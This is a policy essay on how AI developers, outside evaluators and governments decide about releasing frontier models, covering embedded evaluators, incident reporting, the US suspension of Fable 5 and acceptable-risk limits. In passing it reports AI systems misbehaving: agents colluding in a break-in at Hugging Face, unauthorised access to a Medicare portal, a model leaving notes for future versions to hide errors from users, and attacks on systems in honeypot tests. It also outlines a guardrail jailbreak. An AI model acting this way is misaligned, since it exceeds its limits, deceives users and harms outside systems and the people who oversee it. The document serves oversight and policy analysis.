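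Developers have good reasons to withhold some safety information. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some of it would help attackers and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. A company can instead show this material to an outsider who reports on it. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic, the company gave it internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark the conclusions that relied on this evidence. Readers who trust METR learned more than they could from Anthropic's report alone, but they still couldn't check the evidence themselves.

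A company can also assure an outside evaluator of something without showing the evidence. Charnock and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That is better than saying nothing, but METR could not see those results.

Disclosure also has a smaller role here than in medicine, because bystanders can't refuse the risk of an AI release the way patients can refuse a treatment. Publishing the risk protects bystanders only if a regulator, customer or journalist reads about it and can make the developer change its plans.

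### How much testers see before release

Charnock and colleagues divide a tester's access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. They combine the first two into three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the chain of thought | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
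| AL2 | Also retrain the model on the tester's own data and see the probabilities behind its words | Substantial | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Also inspect and alter the model's internal calculations | Comprehensive | Step-changes in ability, or releases that depend on the test results |

The extra access matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who can only ask questions has about a 10% chance of seeing it in 1,000 attempts. A tester who can see the model's probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear, but only if they know which answer to look for. Testers who can retrain the model can also see what it could do if somebody removed its tendency to refuse.

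Outside testers often get only AL1, which is question-and-answer access. By the criteria in the table, a release that depends on the test results may call for AL3. Conditional acceptance depends on those results if the developer means to act on what the testers find.

Testers also get little time. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a few days a tester can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses. Designing a new test, or repeating one that failed for technical reasons, usually takes longer. But a longer testing period can delay the release, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply.

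Giving evaluators more access also creates a security risk. An evaluator could use an unguarded model for an attack, or a thief could steal sensitive information from an honest evaluator. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Developers can reduce this risk by letting evaluators study a model's internals through a controlled interface or on the developer's premises, so that the parameters never leave the developer's computers.

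Testing before release does find serious problems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered Astra's unrequested supply-chain attacks by testing a pre-release version. OpenAI may well have known the result when it decided to release the model, but the public, including OpenAI's customers, learned of it later in September, after the rollout had begun.

### Britain's access to American models

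AISI tests models under voluntary agreements, which proved fragile in September 2026. The institute said in a letter that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Then, on 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

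The US government reversed its position within three weeks, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but did not specify all of the models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, so it is unclear whether AISI had received those released on 22 September. A test of those models that began in October would have come too late to affect their launch.

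The American request had a reasonable purpose if officials wanted to check the security of a new model before sending it abroad. It also shows that a tester can lose access for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. A developer that makes AISI's test a condition of release should therefore decide what happens if the test never takes place, since releasing the model anyway would mean the test was optional.

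### What the EU code requires after release

Testers who finish before release can't see how customers use the model or what attackers learn about it. Before release, a company that has signed the EU code must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as a similar one already assessed, or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. After release, the company must keep collecting evidence about the model's risks and give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

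The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. After learning of the model's involvement, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days to report a death. These duties are much firmer than a promise to cooperate with researchers. The code's weak point is the word "appropriate", which it uses to describe the access evaluators should get. Charnock and colleagues think the word could mean any of their three levels of access. A company could therefore argue that question-and-answer access is enough, even if its evaluators say they need to see inside the model.

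Another weakness is that the deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that monitors its models badly has later deadlines.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Even a good test of a finished model misses much of what a company does with it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that some risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports another example from OpenAI's own research, in which GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users.

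An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can follow training, internal use and decisions as they happen. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised such access in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access" soon after. Anthropic compares this to bank supervision, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six people from METR laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk teams. OpenAI announced four partners on 16 November. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of Apollo, whose conditions at OpenAI are the best documented.

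| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four agreed claims about whether models subvert their controls |
| Talking to staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague, outside a few protected categories | Pre-approved employees; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others |
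| Publishing | No prior approval; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Explaining the gaps | May say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified | May explain how redactions and refusals weaken its conclusions |

METR's terms at Anthropic come close to what Amodei promised, but OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of OpenAI's four partners seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak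 to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee said that a monitor had been switched off for a week, but OpenAI declined to confirm this and no log existed, Apollo could report that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but not what the employee said. A regulator would at least know that a question remained, which is more than an ordinary confidentiality agreement would allow.

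OpenAI's other partners have smaller or different jobs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) likens this to contract work, though he welcomes the help and thinks all four partners are good choices.

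These programmes are too new to judge by what they have caught. Apollo's team is due to stay for four months, so its full results will probably arrive after OpenAI has made several more release decisions.

### Who pays and who edits

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, before METR, was the consultancy Accenture. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that the two companies had run a joint business group since December 2025 and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture may do honest work, but if its report is harsh, it could lose its other business with Anthropic as well as the evaluation fee.

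A nonprofit can avoid some of this pressure if it has its own money. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, and Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs. But there are few such organisations, and METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If its methods miss a problem, both companies' assessments could miss it.

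Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were also seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators publish as late as 5 October. Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Anthropic disputed that it had sought such control in all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval rights over whole reports.

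Anthropic wants evaluators of its most advanced models to be free to publish without prior restriction, but Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that those on the lowest of its three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need its approval to publish. That may be sensible while the company and an evaluator get to know each other. Until it changes, readers can't tell whether SecureBio has published all its findings.

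Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI denied. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, Apollo won't get a full picture from a list of approved interviewees, because people on the list may keep quiet too.

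### Two incidents that came to light late

The clearest results from outside investigators concern events that had already happened. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in with Redwood Research, another safety organisation, and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. These findings went well beyond the fact of the break-in by showing that the isolation between agents had failed as well as the barrier around them. METR is now investigating Anthropic's incidents.

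However, neither outside monitoring nor OpenAI caught the attack while it was under way. The agents broke in between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, noticed first and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

Australia waited much longer. In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI knew about this in August but reported it to Australia only in September, when the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made it public. A five-day deadline like the EU's for cybersecurity breaches would have shortened the delay in reporting the access, but not the earlier delay in detecting it.

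Delays like these can decide whether a limited release is worthwhile. In the earlier invented example, the developer gains 10 units in a month without a leak and loses 170 in a full month with one. With a 10% chance of a leak each month, the average monthly result is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 170 × *D*, or 9 − 17*D*, where *D* is how many months the leak lasts. This is negative once *D* is above about 0.53, or 16 days. OpenAI took at least a month to learn of the access to the Medicare portal. Nobody leaked the OpenAI model, so the cases differ, but if the developer in the example took a month to notice a leak, its average result would be negative.

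There may be more incidents that the public doesn't know about. California has sued OpenAI. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counts the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI has not yet responded to that figure in court, and some of the 80 may be minor. If even a quarter were serious, news coverage would be a poor guide to how often models exceed their instructions.

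### Audits and the power to stop a release

Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It has had some effect, since OpenAI cites it as a reason for its embedded assessments. But Altman's earlier pledge was also voluntary, so OpenAI can choose to be judged by the weaker of the two. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's programme plausibly meets the accord but falls short of the pledge, which the company did not mention in its announcement.

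A law can remove that choice. Illinois has taken up audits of AI developers in legislation, SB 315. A developer can't abandon a legal duty because a competitor has released a better model, and a court can punish a developer that refuses to admit the auditor. But an audited company can still take an unacceptable risk. An auditor who checks whether the developer followed its own safety policy could find full compliance even if the policy sets no limit on risk, and most policies set none. The audit is more useful if it also checks whether the evidence supports the developer's claim about the remaining risk.

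The US government has moved some way towards compulsory reporting. Trump's new AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. How much this helps will depend on the reporting deadline and the penalty for missing it.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that an evaluator may halt a release or a training run. The rights in their agreements concern what evaluators can see and publish. Publication can put pressure on a company, particularly one that hopes to sell shares, but it works slowly and depends on public attention. Apollo warns in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the evaluations may achieve little if they have little influence on decisions about development.

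Governments can stop a release, as the US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed in June. An evaluator could not do so, even with good evidence. Stamos disputed the evidence for the directive, so the case also shows the risk of using this power without agreed evidence.

### The minimum for a real condition

Suppose the developer of the flaw-finding model wants to offer it to forty hospitals and power companies, with outside monitoring as one of the conditions. The monitors would need to choose their own random sample of sessions. They would also need the incident logs, a version of the model with its safeguards off, and permission to speak to any employee in private. METR's position at Anthropic is the nearest existing example.

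To be independent, monitors must own no shares in the developer and have no other significant business with it. The developer can pay them as long as it can't stop paying after a bad report, which a fixed term or an industry fund would ensure. The developer can also remove dangerous details from their reports if the monitors can still publish their conclusions and describe what was removed.

Monitors have to work quickly enough to affect the decision. They should finish their tests before the developer chooses a release date, and the EU's 20 business days is a reasonable default. After release, the developer should have to search its logs on a fixed schedule and report what it finds within days. On the invented figures, it would have 16 days to notice a leak, report it and end access.

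Finally, the developer has to agree in advance which findings will restrict access, and the restrictions have to start without a new decision by its managers. TOUCH had such a rule for missing checklists. An AI developer could stop adding customers whenever a monitoring report is overdue, and suspend the model's unsupervised work within a day of any attack on an outside system. It would need the monitors' agreement to resume. Without such a rule, the monitors can only advise, and the developer has accepted the risk whatever they find.

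A binding trigger will sometimes go off by mistake, so the first restriction should be narrow. A hospital, for example, could keep using the model to examine its own code, with a person approving each step, while the monitors investigate.

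## Who may accept the risk on the public's behalf?

When outside monitors find a problem that the developer thinks is minor, someone has to decide whether the public should go on bearing the risk. If the developer decides, the decision rests with a party that has much less to lose than the public does.

Suppose a release would earn a developer $2 billion but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $5 trillion. The expected cost is $5 billion, so the release is bad for society unless users gain at least $3 billion beyond what they pay. But a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth. Ghaffary and Eastland report a valuation of $965 billion for Anthropic in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. If the developer in the example is worth $1 trillion, its expected loss is only $1 billion, so it can expect to gain $1 billion by releasing the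 model. The other $4 billion of expected cost falls on people outside the company, many of whom have never used its products.

### How aviation sets the limit

Aircraft makers also expose people to danger for profit, but they don't choose how much danger is acceptable. In the US, the regulator sets the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. European guidance uses the same figure and explains the reasoning. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight-hours, and failures in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided by 100 to get the limit for each.

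An AI regulator can't repeat this calculation for engineered pandemics, because there are no accident records to start from, but it could copy aviation's division of labour. The aviation regulator sets the limit, the manufacturer supplies the evidence, and the regulator decides whether that evidence is good enough before the aircraft carries passengers. AI developers have mostly done all three themselves. Newman and colleagues make a similar comparison with food and medicines, where the law doesn't let manufacturers be the only judges of their products' safety.

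### The developer, the government and the public

The best argument for letting the developer decide is that it knows the model best and can act fastest. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, almost two months before the US government set out a procedure for reviewing such models. But a developer also wants to sell its product. Koessler and colleagues warn that once companies have seen a risk estimate, they have strong incentives to argue that the risk is acceptable. These incentives were especially strong in June 2026, when both Anthropic and OpenAI were exploring a sale of shares to the public.

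In a strategy paper, OpenAI argues that democratic governments, rather than individual companies, should make safety decisions (The Decoder, *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*). The Decoder adds that the compulsory testing OpenAI wants would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the US market.

Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set limits on risk. Voters can remove a government, and a government can bind every developer at once, so that a careful company doesn't lose customers to a careless one. A government may also have secret intelligence about likely attackers. However, governments have interests of their own. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a national security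 risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war. President Trump has also suggested a government stake in leading AI companies, which would give the government a financial reason to approve their releases. A government also answers only to its own voters, but a virus or a cyberattack can harm people in other countries.

A wider public process that included academics and civil society groups, as Newman and colleagues want, would give more of the people at risk a say. It can also protect people who are easily overlooked. Koessler and colleagues mention, for example, that US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits on the risk to places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. But consultations take months, and OpenAI matched Mythos Preview in about one month. The public also can't examine classified evidence about a new method of attack. A public process is therefore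 better at setting a general limit than at judging a particular model, which would be the job of a regulator with access to the evidence. The United States had no such arrangement in June 2026, when officials decided that a model already on sale was too dangerous.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. On 12 June, it received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter required the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

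The letter gave no details of the danger. The government's reason became public mainly through David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, whose account appears in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said a trusted partner had shown officials a way round Fable's guardrails that gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

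Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to less capable models. Many, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. If these tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

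Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the result matches the security expert Alex Stamos's review of Amazon's analysis. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw any factual basis for the government's action. His claim about the whole industry is hard to verify, but his view of the analysis deserves weight.

The government's action is easier to defend as a precaution. On that view, the flaws Amazon found matter less than the fact that someone had got past the guardrails, because the next method might unlock much more. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, although testers had not found one in thousands of hours. But the same reasoning applies to every model with similar abilities. Anthropic warned that such a standard would essentially stop all new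 releases, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models. If officials believed that a narrow jailbreak made a model too dangerous, it is difficult to see why they restricted only Anthropic's.

Mythos 5 returned on 26 June for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after about 18 days. Mythos came back first although it had fewer safeguards. The officials were worried about strangers getting round Fable's guardrails, and a jailbreak is much less use to a vetted defender who already has permission to use the model for security work.

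Before the government lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick noted the company's promise to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models. Anthropic's account of the settlement doesn't include how much remaining risk the government agreed to accept, so another developer couldn't use the case to predict how officials would treat its model.

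Part of the difficulty was that nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before the government should act. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily other people could find it

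Anthropic's evidence suggests that Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. A scale agreed in advance would make it harder for either side to change its standard during a dispute. But the companies drafting it also sell AI models, so a regulator should check the scores itself.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The suspension was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that normally comes before a new rule. Officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

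Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, allowing lawyers to examine its legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two main weaknesses. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the restriction to all foreign nationals. It also treated use of the model as a "release" of technology to foreigners. Users receive Fable's answers but never see its parameters or code, and the department's export bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

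The department could reply that a foreign company can use the model's answers to train a copy. But under the same rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program doesn't count as an export, even though skilled engineers can sometimes work out its source code.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework plausible. Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. But he notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access by foreigners. The House would have had little reason to pass it if existing law clearly covered such access. A legal technology company sued over the directive on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

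Even if the directive was lawful, export law is a poor way to decide what risk the public should bear. An American criminal could misuse a jailbroken Fable 5 as easily as a foreign criminal could, but the directive restricted only foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept selling Americans a model with the same weakness. The restriction also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix that weakness.

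Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* adds that private orders of this kind leave the public "in the dark" about the danger. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a clear, fair process based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power and for protection against political favouritism days before the letter arrived.

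### OpenAI's twenty approved customers

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the Trump administration. OpenAI said that Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold and was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks. But it acknowledged that Sol could pose unforeseen risks, especially if users combined the model with other tools. OpenAI objected to making government approval a lasting arrangement and released Sol to the public on 9 July.

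| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended users | General public | Selected cyber defenders | General public, after a preview |
| Government's action | Licence required for access by any foreign national | Same as for Fable 5 | Request to limit the release |
| Access during the restriction | None | None for two weeks, then a small approved group | About 20 approved customers |
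| End of the restriction | Controls lifted 30 June, access back 1 July | Controls lifted 30 June | Public release 9 July |

OpenAI was responding to a request rather than an order. This made the process less disruptive but harder to challenge, because a court can review an order more easily than a request a company has accepted. OpenAI had good reason to accept, since the government had shut down its main rival's newest models two weeks earlier.

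OpenAI did not name the 20 customers at the time, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the administration had approved those with the greatest need. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that officials were deciding company by company who got the newest models: "No law. No process. No oversight." Her objection would apply even if all 20 customers were well chosen.

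A short preview can give defenders a head start and let the developer correct early mistakes. But two weeks with 20 customers isn't enough to show that a model is safe. In OpenAI's later honeypot test, Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of cases.

### A voluntary review with unpublished rules

Trump signed an executive order on the review of advanced models on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the review as voluntary. If officials designate a submitted model a "covered frontier model", the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Under the EU's code of practice, a similar period, 20 business days, is appropriate for most outside evaluations.

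Officials use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the order covers. Developers can work with the government to choose the trusted partners, but the order gives no criteria for choosing them. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a previous draft allowed 90 days, and that an early draft would have made the review compulsory. The final order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence. The article also cites Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who feared that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies it disliked.

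Officials finished the detailed framework by the deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear. The public did not know which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped developers from sharing their models with other governments. The second point mattered in practice because the White House had asked in September for new models to be kept from Britain's AI Security Institute.

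The government has good reasons to keep its tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and attackers could learn which abilities the government fears most. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a simpler measure that developers could use to tell whether to expect a review. US export rules for hardware already use public measures such as processor speed. The government could also publish the level of risk it is willing to accept, which would not reveal any test questions.

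Some analysts think the voluntary review has become a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cited the treatment of Fable 5 and Sol as evidence, and the Center for American Progress, a think tank on the other side of American politics, reached a similar conclusion. The cases partly support this view, since both companies had to satisfy officials before offering their newest models to everyone. But a licensing system normally has published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. The companies faced some of the burdens of licensing without these protections, and the public did not learn what standard the government had applied.

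Congress could supply the missing rules. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that the government tests required by the order would also be a good foundation for a mandatory system. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would provide for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. The proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act includes independent audits and security testing.

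### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has published rules for restricting a model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it has serious, well-supported concerns about a large-scale risk, it can ask the developer to reduce that risk. Where necessary, it can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, or to withdraw or recall it. A developer that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

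These powers fit the problem better than US export controls because they depend on how dangerous the model is rather than on its users' nationality. They apply to every company that offers such a model in the EU, and a company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. But the Act doesn't require the Commission to approve a model before release, and it doesn't set a numerical limit on risk. Companies still define their own risk tiers under the code of practice, and the Commission has to judge whether those tiers are sensible.

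The Commission's control over access also stops at the EU's borders. If the Commission forced a company to withdraw a model from Europe, an attacker elsewhere could still use it against a French hospital.

A fair process also takes time, and some dangers require faster action. The US government got Fable 5 switched off within hours, which would have been valuable if the jailbreak had been as serious as Sacks claimed. A law could allow such an emergency suspension but make it expire after, say, 14 days unless the government published its reasons and an independent panel confirmed them. The panel could examine classified evidence in private. Under such a law, the government would have had to justify keeping Fable 5 offline for the last few days or let it return.

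### Asking the public how much risk is acceptable

None of these procedures involves asking the public what level of risk it would accept. Researchers have tried to estimate this level for other technologies. In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr compared accident statistics with the benefits of various activities and estimated that people accept roughly a thousand times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them, such as electricity generation. He assumed that people had accepted the risks they lived with, but they may have had no way to reduce them.

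In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues surveyed members of a civic organisation in Oregon and their spouses about 30 activities and technologies. The respondents thought the current risk from most of them was too high, but they would tolerate more risk from those they considered more beneficial. The group was small and did not represent the whole country, and the survey took place long before modern AI. Still, the findings give some support to both sides of the debate about release.

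A similar survey about AI would be hard to design. Few people have a clear sense of how a risk of 1 in 100,000 differs from 1 in a million, and their answers would depend on which benefits the questioner described. A regulator could make the question easier by comparing the new risk with familiar ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did this after public consultation, when it set a safety goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. The ordinary accident risk is about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit is 5 in 10 million a year.

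That limit, applied to AI misuse in a country of 340 million people, would allow an average of 170 deaths a year. The regulator could ask a representative group of citizens whether that was too many, after they had heard from doctors, security experts and the developers. It should also ask whether they would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that killed 170,000 people, which gives the same average. Many would probably want a stricter limit for the disaster. The limit would also have to cover all AI models together, because ten developers that each used the full allowance could cause 1,700 deaths a year.

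## Does holding back reduce the risk when others go on?

A public limit on risk would cover all AI models together, but each developer controls only its own. A developer that withholds a risky model may give up the benefits without making the public much safer, because a rival sells something similar. Anthropic dropped a promise to pause in February 2026, partly because of this argument.

### When a rival has already released

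Customers who can't get a careful developer's model may use a rival's instead. The careful developer then loses income, staff and influence over safety standards, and a less careful company leads the field.

In the invented example of the flaw-finding model, limited release had a monthly benefit of 30 units and a 0.1% chance of a loss of 20,000. Suppose a rival has already put a similar model on general release, which makes the monthly chance of the loss 1%. Limited release by the careful developer adds 0.1 percentage points to that chance, but it also removes 0.1 points, because its forty hospitals and power companies use the model to repair flaws that the rival's customers could have exploited. The chance of the loss is 1% whether the developer releases the model or not, so releasing is better than withholding by the full 30 units.

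A total risk of 1% is also twenty times the 0.05% ceiling in the earlier example, so the developer can be right to release its model even though the public bears far too much risk.

The rival's 1% risk is the same whether or not the developer releases its model, so it cancels out of the comparison. Limited release was worth 10 units a month without a rival and is worth 30 with one, and the extra 20 come entirely from the defenders' repairs. Pointing to a careless rival therefore strengthens the case for release only if the developer can show that its own model would reduce the danger from that rival. The release could also increase that danger. If the rival responded by cutting its safety tests to launch its next model sooner, and this raised the chance of the loss by more than 0.15 percentage points, the added expected loss would exceed the 30 units of benefit.

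The argument that holding back does little to reduce risk when other developers go on is stronger for misuse than for models that exceed their instructions. A criminal can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so one careful developer may hardly reduce the number of attacks. But a model can attack outside systems by itself only if somebody runs it. Not releasing it prevents the attacks it would have made while customers were using it, unless those customers move to a rival's model with a similar fault.

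### Every developer can say the same

If ten developers each add 0.1 percentage points to the monthly chance of the loss, the total is 1%. Each can correctly say that withdrawing its own model would still leave 0.9%, or eighteen times the ceiling, but if they all act on this, nobody withdraws and the total stays at 1%.

This can happen even if every company would prefer to wait. Suppose developers A and B would each earn 30 units a month by releasing a model, and every release costs A and B 20 units each in expected lawsuits, stricter regulation and lost public trust. The table shows the monthly result for each company.

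| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −20, B: +10 |
| A releases | A: +10, B: −20 | A: −10, B: −10 |

Each company is 10 units better off if it releases, whatever the other does. So both release and each loses 10 units a month, although they could have broken even if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The figures leave out the harm to the public, which neither company pays for.

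None of this proves that one company should hold back alone, since A would lose 20 units by waiting while B released. But a company that justifies releasing by saying others will do so anyway should be willing to support a rule that binds everyone, because the rule would remove that reason. If it also opposes the rule, competition is probably not its only reason for releasing.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

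Anthropic had promised to pause training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back that promise in the February 2026 update of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

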